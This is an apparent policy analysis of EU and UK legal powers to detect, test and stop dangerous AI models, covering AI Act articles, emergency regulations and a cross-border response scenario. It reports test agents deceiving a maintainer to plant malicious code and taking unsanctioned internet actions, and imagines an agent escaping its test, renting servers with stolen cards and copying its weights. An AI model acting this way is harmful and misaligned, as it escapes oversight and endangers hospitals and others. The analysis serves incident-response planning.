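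The AI Office can act on a developer's incident report, a news story or a tip without waiting for the panel. Help Net Security describes an anonymous inbox for people who work with developers and a complaints channel for companies that build products on the developers' models. The complaints form for the general public does not cover the duties of model developers.

A request under Article 91 must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines. The developer has to answer. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to send a request.

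Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to demand the weights, the source code and every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the testers do. CAISI, the American testing centre, can only ask for such access.

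Article 93 lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not mention an evaluation. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore request the most drastic measures with less preparation than milder ones, though a court would still expect evidence that they were proportionate.

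For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as preventing further supply, and recall as getting the system back from customers or disabling it. The same distinction presumably applies to models. If a model runs on its developer's servers, either measure could mean cutting off access for European customers. Neither measure would remove copies that people have already downloaded to their own machines.

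Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and let it see the evidence behind them. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A fine would come too late to contain an incident, but the prospect of being fined gives a developer a strong reason to accept an earlier request.

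### The emergency route

Under the procedural rules, the Commission can order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market. It can do so before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding of infringement, meaning the evidence at first sight suggests that the developer has broken the Act.

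In an emergency, the Commission could therefore skip the panel's alert, the document request, the evaluation and the optional talks. It could probably also postpone the hearing. The EU's general law on market surveillance, which the Act extends to model developers, gives a company at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure, but allows an authority to act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases.

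If the panel sends a complete alert on Monday 7 December 2026, a restriction could follow 70 days later, on 15 February 2027. This assumes that the AI Office takes its full two weeks, allows two more for documents and four for an evaluation, and then gives the company ten working days to comment. The periods for documents and evaluation are guesses, and both could easily be longer. No rule prevents a decision on 7 December itself under the emergency route, but officials would still have to collect evidence, consult the Commission's lawyers and get the decision adopted, so three to seven days seems more realistic.

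This route has two legal weaknesses. The Act does not mention interim measures for general-purpose models, and although it lets the Commission write detailed rules for evaluations and fines, such rules may not add to the law. A developer could therefore argue that the Commission has given itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already allows it to seek a withdrawal without an evaluation, and that the rules only explain how to do so quickly.

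The other weakness is that Article 101 lists refusing a request under Article 93 as a reason for a fine, but not disobeying an interim order. A careful Commission would therefore send the order and the request on the same day.

Interim measures also require a suspected infringement, so they may not be available for a dangerous model whose developer has complied with the Act. But the Commission could often argue that the developer had failed in its duty to reduce systemic risks. That argument is harder for models that were on the market before August 2025, because their developers have until August 2027 to comply.

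### Products built on a model

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU law, supervise most AI systems. Under Article 79 of the AI Act, an authority that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, and the company has at most 15 working days to do so. If the company does not, the authority can provisionally ban the system in its own country. The ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months.

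The authority must inform the Commission and the other member states without undue delay if the breach extends beyond its own country or if the authority imposes a provisional measure. A fault in a widely used model would usually meet the first condition. But the duty starts after the authority has evaluated the product, so the AI Office might not learn of a problem when it is first reported.

These powers are limited until December 2027, because Article 79 allows a ban only if a product breaks the Act, and most of the requirements for high-risk products do not apply yet. The same delay limits Article 82, which covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Authorities can use other laws in the meantime. For example, if a tool that calculates drug doses starts to recommend overdoses, a national regulator can restrict it under the EU's medical device rules.

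The AI Office has sole charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Under the July amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU, order it to preserve data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It must notify the national authority concerned before it restricts a product. If the emergency involves a developer's own chatbot, the Office may therefore do better to act against the chatbot than against the model behind it.

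A national authority that suspects such a chatbot of breaking the Act can ask the AI Office to look into it. The Office must reply without undue delay, but it has up to four months to say whether it will act.

### The EU's crisis arrangements

If an AI agent attacked hospitals or power companies in several countries at once, the EU could also use arrangements designed for other emergencies. EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, brings together the national authorities that manage large cyber incidents. Its members share information, assess the likely consequences and advise political leaders, and ENISA provides the secretariat. A separate network of national computer emergency teams exchanges technical details.

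EU-CyCLONe cannot order a developer to do anything. The Commission takes part in the network when a major incident is likely to affect important services. The 2022 directive that governs the network gives the AI Office no role, so someone in the Commission would have to involve it.

At a higher level, the country that holds the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states' governments meet, can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). It can do so to share information or, with full activation, to bring governments and EU institutions together to prepare joint decisions. Ireland holds the presidency until the end of December 2026. The EU fully activated the IPCR for the refugee crisis in 2015, for COVID-19 in March 2020 and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

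Neither arrangement is publicly known to have been activated for an AI incident. Much of EU-CyCLONe's work is confidential, so national cyber officials may well have discussed the 2026 incidents with each other without disclosing it.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered model security, independent outside testing and how developers monitor models already on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Commissioner Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the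 most advanced models.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. It concerned copyright and transparency, so it has little bearing on emergencies.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a developer into thinking it may decline to answer. Under the July amendments, a company may decline a "simple request" about an AI system, although it can be fined for a false answer. Requests about models fall under Article 91, which requires an answer.

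On 11 October the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. A request does not mean the Commission has found a breach. The Italian news site Punto Informatico reported in October that the Commission was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission can investigate before it opens formal proceedings, so this may mean only that officials were asking more questions.

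On 11 September the Commission's spokesperson, Regnier, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with actual incidents. No evaluation, restriction, interim order or fine under the Act's model rules had become public by mid-October, though the Commission may have acted since then or in confidence.

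The European Commission had already used a different law in January 2026, when it opened an investigation of the social network X over sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok. That case falls under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

### A model never offered in Europe

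Suppose an American developer runs a model only in its own laboratory, and an agent based on it breaks into a Belgian hospital's computers and disables them. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, but this developer has not supplied the model to anyone in Europe. The Act also covers some foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU, but a hospital under attack probably isn't using the agent's output.

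The Commission official who said the rules apply when an escaped model affects the EU market would probably disagree. Even if a court accepted that view, a restriction would achieve little. The Commission can request that a developer stop supplying a model in Europe, but this developer never supplied it there, and the agent would keep running on its American server.

If the developer sells other models in the EU, the Commission has some leverage because it can ask how the company manages their risks, and a company that wants to keep its European customers would probably cooperate. If the developer has no business in Europe, the Belgian authorities would have to help the hospital disconnect its systems and ask the FBI or the developer to stop the agent. The EU can freeze the assets of foreigners responsible for cyberattacks, but it designed those sanctions for deliberate attacks, and all member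 states must agree to them.

### Legal clarity and speed

The EU has a much clearer legal basis for restricting a model than the US government had for its June export-control order against Anthropic. Article 93 explicitly covers restriction, withdrawal and recall, and it applies to use of a model by Europeans as well as foreigners. But US officials issued a binding letter about a day after the first warning. The US order lasted 18 days, less than the 21 days a developer has to answer the Commission's preliminary findings before it can be fined.

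Interim measures could make the EU almost as fast, but they are the part of its system most open to challenge in court. The EU could remove much of the doubt by writing the power to order them into the Act, with a fine for disobeying an order and a hearing within a few days. The Commission would still depend on the developer to stop an agent already running outside Europe.

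## Who would act in the United Kingdom

The UK government has a well-funded AI testing body, UK AISI, but no office has a legal power written specifically to stop a dangerous AI model. In a severe emergency, ministers could probably use Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to order a British data centre to shut a model down, though no government appears ever to have used Part 2. Such an order would have little effect on a model running in the United States. In early December 2026, a bill that would give ministers non-emergency powers over data centres was in its late stages in Parliament.

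### What UK AISI can and cannot do

UK AISI tests frontier models before and after release, reports weaknesses to the developers and advises other parts of government. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and focused it on security risks such as chemical weapons and cyberattacks, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprinted New York Times article, says it has roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government funding. That sum probably covers several years, because AP's and Transformer's comparisons with CAISI imply a budget of about $80 million to $90 million a year.

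The institute can work fast. In April 2026 it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced it. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model. In mid-2026 the institute's chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser, so an urgent warning would probably have reached the top of government quickly.

UK AISI's access to models depends on voluntary agreements, and it lost some of that access in 2026. The US export-control order cut it off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. In a letter published in September, UK AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the newer Mythos 5.1. Press reports that month said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete.

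On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

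UK AISI cannot compel a developer to give it access. It also cannot require anyone to report an incident, or order a company to stop training, selling or running a model.

### The test runs of July 2026

UK AISI had an incident of its own in July 2026, when it ran seven models through a hacking challenge, 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm.

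Staff had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters to measure what the models could do at their most capable, so the agents had not escaped. The agents began misbehaving on 25 July, but UK AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff stopped every run within an hour, a much faster response than OpenAI's earlier that month, but the agents had by then been misbehaving for up to three days. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on the security changes it had made since the incident and the work that remained.

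UK AISI probably had no legal duty to tell anyone outside government. The UK has no law on reporting AI incidents, and its cybersecurity reporting rules cover operators of essential services and certain digital companies. Data protection law requires an organisation to notify the regulator within 72 hours if a breach of personal data puts people at risk, but there is no sign that anyone obtained such data from the institute. UK AISI may still have had to notify the two developers under its agreements with them, or other officials under internal security rules.

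Before publishing its report, UK AISI notified GitHub, the code-hosting company on whose site much of the activity took place. GitHub suspended the account the agent had created, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, and the two organisations removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users concerned. UK AISI also contacted other affected parties, worked with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned an outside review with METR. It went public days after Anthropic disclosed its own incidents, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Its public account does not mention notifying ministers, a regulator or the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), though a government body is very unlikely to have published such a report without telling ministers first.

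### Lead departments and COBR

In the UK, each kind of emergency has a lead department, which plans for it and runs the national response. The health department leads on a pandemic, for instance, and the energy department on a major power cut. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, can convene a crisis committee called COBR (named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms) if an emergency is severe or involves several departments. The prime minister or another senior minister usually chairs it. COBR has no legal powers, so any order has to come from a minister or regulator with the legal power to give it.

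COBR can meet quickly. The WannaCry ransomware attack hit hospitals on 12 May 2017, and the home secretary chaired a COBR meeting the next day. But the National Audit Office later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the health service's response, because the service had not rehearsed for a national cyberattack.

An AI incident could be harder to assign to a department. If an agent attacks hospitals, the health department is the obvious one to lead. But if an agent on British servers is attacking companies abroad, or a test shows that a model could help someone make a pathogen, several departments could each expect another to lead.

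In October 2026 the government was still working out how to respond. Narayan announced that the NCSC, UK AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to contain incidents involving AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. He, the cyber minister and the security minister would jointly lead the search for weaknesses in government systems. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026) notes that the government still had to settle the details of the wider plans with Parliament, technical experts and operators of essential services.

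### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets ministers make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on them. It defines an emergency as any of the following:

- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK, or in a part or region of it;
- an event or situation that threatens serious damage to the environment there;
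- war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security.

Damage to human welfare covers death, illness, homelessness, damage to property, and disruption of communications, transport, health services or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. An agent that disabled hospitals could therefore cause an emergency even if nobody had intended the attack or the agent was running abroad. If the agent only stole military secrets, the government would have to connect the theft with war or terrorism to treat it as an emergency.

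Ministers can use Part 2 only if an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur, and if new regulations are necessary and urgently needed. Regulations can be necessary even if a suitable law already exists, if relying on that law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough. The monarch normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but the prime minister or another senior minister can make them directly if waiting for the monarch might cause serious damage.

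Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. They can ban an activity, confiscate or destroy property, and let an official give orders by word of mouth. The main limits are:

- They must be proportionate and compatible with human rights, and must specify the parts or regions of the UK they cover.
- They cannot impose military service, ban strikes, or amend Part 2 or the Human Rights Act.
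- They cannot create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.
- They lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones.
- Ministers must put them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days after that unless both Houses approve them.

If a minister made regulations on 8 December 2026 and put them before Parliament the next day, they would lapse at the end of 15 December unless Parliament approved them. With approval, they could last until the end of 6 January 2027. If Parliament was on a break and not due back within five days of the regulations being made, it would have to return within that time.

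During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed in under a week in March 2020. There is no record of ministers using Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, so officials would have no precedent to follow, and a court would have no earlier ruling on how strictly to apply its conditions.

### Ordering a data centre to shut a model down

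Suppose that in early December 2026 an AI agent on rented machines in a data centre west of London disrupts the laboratories that test blood for several hospitals, and surgeons have to postpone operations. This would very probably count as an emergency, and a minister could make regulations ordering the data centre to switch off the machines, with a criminal penalty for refusing.

It would be harder to show that emergency regulations were necessary. They would not be needed if the cloud company would close the account after a telephone call from the NCSC. Ministers can also require Ofcom, the communications regulator, to restrict or suspend a network for reasons of public safety or national security under the Communications Act 2003, which might be enough to cut the agent's connection.

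Regulations would be most useful if the cloud company refused to act. They might also help if nobody could tell which machines the agent was using and officials wanted to disconnect a whole building. But an order that broad could cut off other hospitals and banks, so it would be harder to defend as proportionate.

If the machines were in Virginia, Britain would still face an emergency, but British officials could not enforce an order in the United States. They could make British internet companies block traffic from those machines, which would protect the laboratories until the agent moved to other machines. To stop the agent, they would have to ask its developer, the cloud company or the FBI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so ministers could at least give orders to its staff, but its models may well run on Google's servers abroad.

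Part 2 is poorly suited to a dangerous capability finding, because a test showing that a model could help make a pathogen probably would not mean that an emergency was about to occur. Ministers would have a better argument for using it if the developer planned to publish the model's weights the next morning.

### The NCSC and the regulators

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, is probably the first national body a British victim of an AI-enabled attack would call. It advises organisations, helps them recover from serious attacks and warns others, but it cannot order a company to do anything. In its 2026 annual review, it counted 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, 80 of them nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. In a year, its free Early Warning service matched more than 50 million suspicious events to organisations and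 notified those organisations.

techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that none of the AI use the NCSC saw in real attacks had made a new class of attack possible. The NCSC's usual methods should therefore still work against criminals who use AI. They may work less well against AI agents that stray from a test, and perhaps only the developer can stop those agents.

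Two regulators can give orders, but only within their own fields. The data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office, can order a company to stop using personal data unlawfully and can fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also enforces the current cybersecurity rules for cloud companies. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act 2023, which covers illegal content and content harmful to children on services such as social networks. It can impose large fines and ask a court to block a service. These powers could help against a chatbot that produces abuse images, but not against an AI agent that breaks into a factory's computer systems.

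| Office | What it could do in an AI incident | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Test the model | Needs the developer's consent |
| NCSC | Help victims and warn others | Cannot give orders |
| Data protection regulator | Stop unlawful use of personal data; fine companies | Little use if no personal data is involved |
| Ofcom | Fine an online service or ask a court to block it | Concerned mainly with online content |
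| COBR | Bring ministers, officials and experts together | No legal powers of its own |
| Senior minister | Make emergency regulations | Severe emergencies only; hard to enforce abroad |

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill would update the 2018 cybersecurity rules for essential services. NCSC's *cyber security resilience bill policy statement* explains that it would extend the rules to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and critical suppliers. Organisations would also have to report more kinds of incident to their regulators.

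As introduced, the bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. It would also let ministers direct the organisations it covers to deal with cyber threats to national security. In the blood-testing example, such a direction would be a much more natural way than emergency regulations to make a data centre disconnect the agent.

After the summer's incidents, the government proposed an amendment on 19 October 2026 that would help it find out how AI cybersecurity incidents happen, with further regulations and consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The House of Lords added the clause, and MPs debated it in late November.

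Accounts of the clause differ. Miller, whose company sells security technology, describes it in the opinion piece *Cyber security* as a power to gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident. He objects that companies could still keep quiet about near-misses. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, fears that officials could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Both accounts could be right, since officials might gather information by inspecting and testing. Neither includes a power to stop a model.

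Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that in early September ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. There is no public sign that they put such a power in the bill.

By early December there was also no public sign that the bill had become law. On 3 December the government announced separate plans to make medium and large companies report ransomware attacks within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the government intends to do this through a National Security Bill. The plans would not cover an agent that broke in without demanding money.

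### AI in the national risk assessment

The UK government's risk assessment influences which emergencies its departments prepare for. According to Mengesha and colleagues, it ranks risks by likelihood and impact, and leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years. The risk register treats AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than as a sudden event that needs its own response.

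Departments can still prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks as part of their work on cyberattacks. The NCSC has said the country should be ready for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, which falls inside the assessment's time limit. A model escaping from its developer fits less easily into any existing category.

The National Capabilities Assessment examines what the government can do in a crisis. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the UK's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team looked for weaknesses in the assessment. The Cabinet Office led the work with support from the Government Office for Science. Mengesha and colleagues consider it the only current way to prepare the UK for a sudden AI emergency, but they point out that it has no AI scenarios to test the capabilities against. They also found that no body was responsible for working out which capabilities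 an AI emergency would require across departments.

### Whether Britain needs a frontier AI law

British governments have generally preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in the industries that use it. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that in October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but said the government would not rely on law alone, pointing to Britain's scientific expertise and institutions. The government had rejected a "kill switch" for AI models, which Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues could work only with international agreement.

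The United Kingdom has practical reasons for caution. Most frontier developers are American, and a developer that disliked British rules could release its models elsewhere first. Amending a bill already in Parliament is also quicker than starting a new one.

On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator because of the scale and seriousness of AI's threats to human rights. The same month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by making the authorities ineffective, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It has no government backing, and such bills rarely become law.

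In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a more detailed proposal, described in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee wants a bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from UK AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of developers' safety claims, pause risky training and testing, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and UK AISI would supply the technical evidence.

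Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the government's October plans because they included no new regulatory power, timetable or duty on AI developers. She also warned that any duty to report incidents might apply only to the victims. The amendment of 19 October would partly address her criticism by letting the government ask questions after an incident.

The committee's proposal is stronger than the government's approach. Keeping the regulator separate would let UK AISI remain a technical partner that developers have less reason to fear. Parliament could also make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would give developers a commercial reason to resist pressure to shut British testers out. This would do little about a model that an American developer uses only in its own laboratory. British law would have the most force over data centres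 in Britain and developers with staff there. For them, an ordinary power to order a temporary shutdown, with a quick appeal to a court, would be safer than relying on the emergency provisions of a 2004 act, which have never been used.

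## Where the response would break between offices and countries

If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory, ran on servers in Ireland and disabled hospital software in Britain and the United States, the hospitals would get help within hours, but it could take days to work out which developer to call. The weakest handoffs are probably from the developer to any government and from the cybersecurity agencies to the offices that deal with AI models. Some of these weaknesses showed in 2026, while others are inferred from the rules.

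### An agent escapes to Ireland

Suppose a Californian developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice is testing an unreleased frontier model's hacking skills. On the night of Tuesday 8 December 2026, an agent escapes the test environment. It uses stolen card details to rent servers near Dublin from an American cloud company, copies the model's weights there and keeps running. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday it breaks into a software company in Manchester and disables a program that hospitals in Britain and the United States use to send blood-test results. The developer discovers the escape 70 hours after the attack, which is quicker than in July, when OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in.

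In the first hour, the Manchester company knows its program has failed, and British hospitals know that results have stopped arriving. It is 5 a.m. in New York, so fewer people there have noticed. Nobody suspects an AI agent. The company disconnects the affected machines and calls the National Cyber Security Centre, which can only advise. No report is due yet, and officials could not usefully order anything because they don't know where the attack is coming from.

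By hour 24, investigators have traced the attack to the servers near Dublin. The NCSC has probably told CISA and Ireland's own National Cyber Security Centre, and the British health department is leading the UK response. They all assume criminals are responsible. The cloud company probably has nothing to report under the EU's NIS2 rules, since its own service is working normally.

The cloud company can close the account under its terms of service. If it hesitates, the Irish police can ask a judge for a warrant to search the data centre and seize the machines. The FBI can seek a warrant for the customer's records, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that American companies store abroad. British ministers have no authority over the data centre, though they could get British internet companies to block its traffic.

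Mistaking the agent for a gang of hackers may speed up the response. The Irish warrant requires a suspected crime, and it is easier to suspect a gang than to explain who committed a crime when a laboratory test went wrong. If the cloud company closes the account that afternoon, 30 hours after the attack, that stops the copy near Dublin. But nobody has called the developer, whose logs are the best evidence of whether there are other copies.

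At hour 72, on Saturday morning, the developer has known about the escape for two hours. British hospitals must now report to the health department under the 2018 cybersecurity rules, and the Manchester company must tell the data protection regulator if the attack put patients at risk by exposing their data. Their notices describe an unknown intruder. American hospitals have no similar federal deadline because the CIRCIA rule is not in force. The US law that protects companies when they share details of cyber threats was due to expire on Friday, so some hospital lawyers may be advising caution.

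The White House task force expects the developer to report immediately, but that expectation is not binding. California's SB 53 may require the developer to warn an authority within 24 hours if lives are at risk. The developer knows about the servers near Dublin but not the blood tests, so it may not realise that this rule could apply. The cybersecurity agencies, which do know about the blood tests, are unaware of the developer.

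**Day 5.** If the developer calls the FBI and CAISI on Sunday and agents recognise the Dublin servers, officials in Washington and London will know by Monday 14 December that the intruder was an escaped model. CAISI and UK AISI could study the model to judge whether it has hidden other copies of itself, but only with the developer's consent.

The developer's report to the EU AI Office is due that Monday if the attack counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Otherwise it is due on 17 December, under the Code's five-day deadline for a model that copies out its own weights. The Commission could demand documents, and even the weights, if the AI Act covers the model. The developer could object that it was still testing the model and had never sold it in Europe, and that no European hospital was harmed. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, could activate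 the EU's political crisis arrangements but would have little reason to with no victims in the EU.

By 24 December, 15 days after the attack, the developer may still not have told California about it. If someone was injured, the developer's report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services isn't due until 26 December. The FTC could demand the developer's records by then, although it took 93 days to do so after the Hugging Face break-in.

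The 70-hour delay is an assumption, and the developer's deadlines in Brussels and Sacramento depend on it. If the developer had taken nine days, as OpenAI did, its ordinary SB 53 report would not have been due until early January.

### The five tasks in each jurisdiction

| Task | Jurisdiction | Office | Legal basis | Deadline | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn of it | US | California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours to another authority if lives are at risk | On the developer, if someone is injured |
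| Learn of it | EU | AI Office | AI Act, Article 55; Code of Practice | 2 or 5 days under the Code | Disputed for a model in testing |
| Learn of it | UK | Health department; data protection regulator | 2018 cybersecurity rules; data protection law | 72 hours | On the victims, not the developer |
| Check it | US | CAISI and NSA | Voluntary agreements | None | No |
| Check it | EU | AI Office | AI Act, Article 92 | Set in each request | Yes, if the Act covers the model |
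| Check it | UK | UK AISI | Voluntary agreements | None | No |
| Stop it | US | FBI | Court order | None | On companies under US jurisdiction |
| Stop it | EU | Irish police | Search warrant | None | Yes |
| Stop it | UK | Senior minister | Civil Contingencies Act, Part 2 | None | Yes, but not in Ireland |
| Contain damage | US | CISA and FBI | 2016 presidential directive | None | No |
| Contain damage | EU | Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre | NIS2 | None | Mainly advice |
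| Contain damage | UK | NCSC | Advisory role | None | No |
| Warn others | US | CISA | Advisory role | None | No |
| Warn others | EU | National cyber authorities | NIS2 | Without undue delay | On the authorities, towards affected EU countries |
| Warn others | UK | NCSC | Advisory role | None | No |

Only the AI Office has binding power to examine the model, and its authority over an unreleased American model is uncertain. CAISI and UK AISI have more experience testing such models but need consent to do so. The Irish police have the clearest power to stop the copy, though they have no special role in AI and might never learn that they had seized a frontier model.

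### The handoffs most likely to fail

| Handoff | Likely failure in this example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developer to government | The developer reports late, or decides that no law applies | Seen in 2026, in the visa applications |
| Testing body to an office with powers | CAISI confirms the danger but has no published rule on whom to tell | Inferred |
| State to federal | California receives a report and does not pass it on | Inferred |
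| Cyber agency to model regulator | The NCSC and CISA know of the attack, but the AI Office does not | Inferred |
| Penalty to open reporting | The developer's lawyers limit what it tells officials | Conflict of roles seen; effect on reports inferred |
| Country to country | One government's decision cuts off another's experts | Seen in June, when UK AISI lost access to two models |

Of all the handoffs, the one from developer to government has the most evidence that it would fail. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report after an AI system broke out. Part of the problem is how the laws define an incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) notes that the AI Act and SB 53 mostly require a developer to report only after harm has occurred. A developer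 may know that its model's weights have left its systems but be unable to see the harm that follows.

Their alternative borrows from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of even a single case of smallpox. Governments would raise an alarm immediately over stolen weights, a developer's loss of control or help with a weapon of mass destruction, even if no one had been hurt. The Dublin copy would qualify on Tuesday night, before the attack on Manchester, if the developer noticed it. When the team applied its full set of eight criteria to ten incidents, five qualified for an international response, two for an alert and three for no action. Because the team also designed the criteria, this test checks their logic but isn't independent evidence that they would work.

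The same paper suggests a partial fix for the handoff between cyber agencies and model regulators. EU financial rules require banks to count computer failures with the same cause together, even if each is too small to report on its own. If health authorities did likewise, a few delayed blood tests in Leeds and a few in Boston would count as one incident. An analyst would still have to suspect an AI model and know to report it to the AI Office.

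There is less evidence about testing bodies. In June, a telephone call from Amazon prompted the action against Anthropic's models. No CAISI finding is known to have prompted it, though CAISI may have had nothing urgent to pass on. No SB 53 report is known to have been misplaced between California and the federal government, but the act lets California decide whether to forward reports.

Officials have also asked developers to be frank while threatening them. In the October interview in which he called for candid dialogue, Clayton also said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", MeriTalk reported. His vice chair, Ferguson, runs the agency that is investigating two developers. It is not known whether any developer has told the task force less as a result.

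### Links between governments

The American and British testing institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to work together on tests and share information. That November they joined an international network of such institutes that also includes the EU. These arrangements are mainly for research and did not protect UK AISI's access to Anthropic's models in June. In the Dublin example, UK AISI could lose access to the escaped model in the same way while British hospitals were still dealing with the damage.

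The cybersecurity agencies are more used to working together. CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the British NCSC often publish joint warnings with their counterparts in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Ireland works mainly through the EU's network of emergency teams. Britain left that network with Brexit, but its trade agreement with the EU provides for voluntary cooperation. British officials would therefore very likely call Dublin on the first day, but officials in both countries are much less likely to call the AI Office, because it has no formal role in the EU's cyber crisis network.

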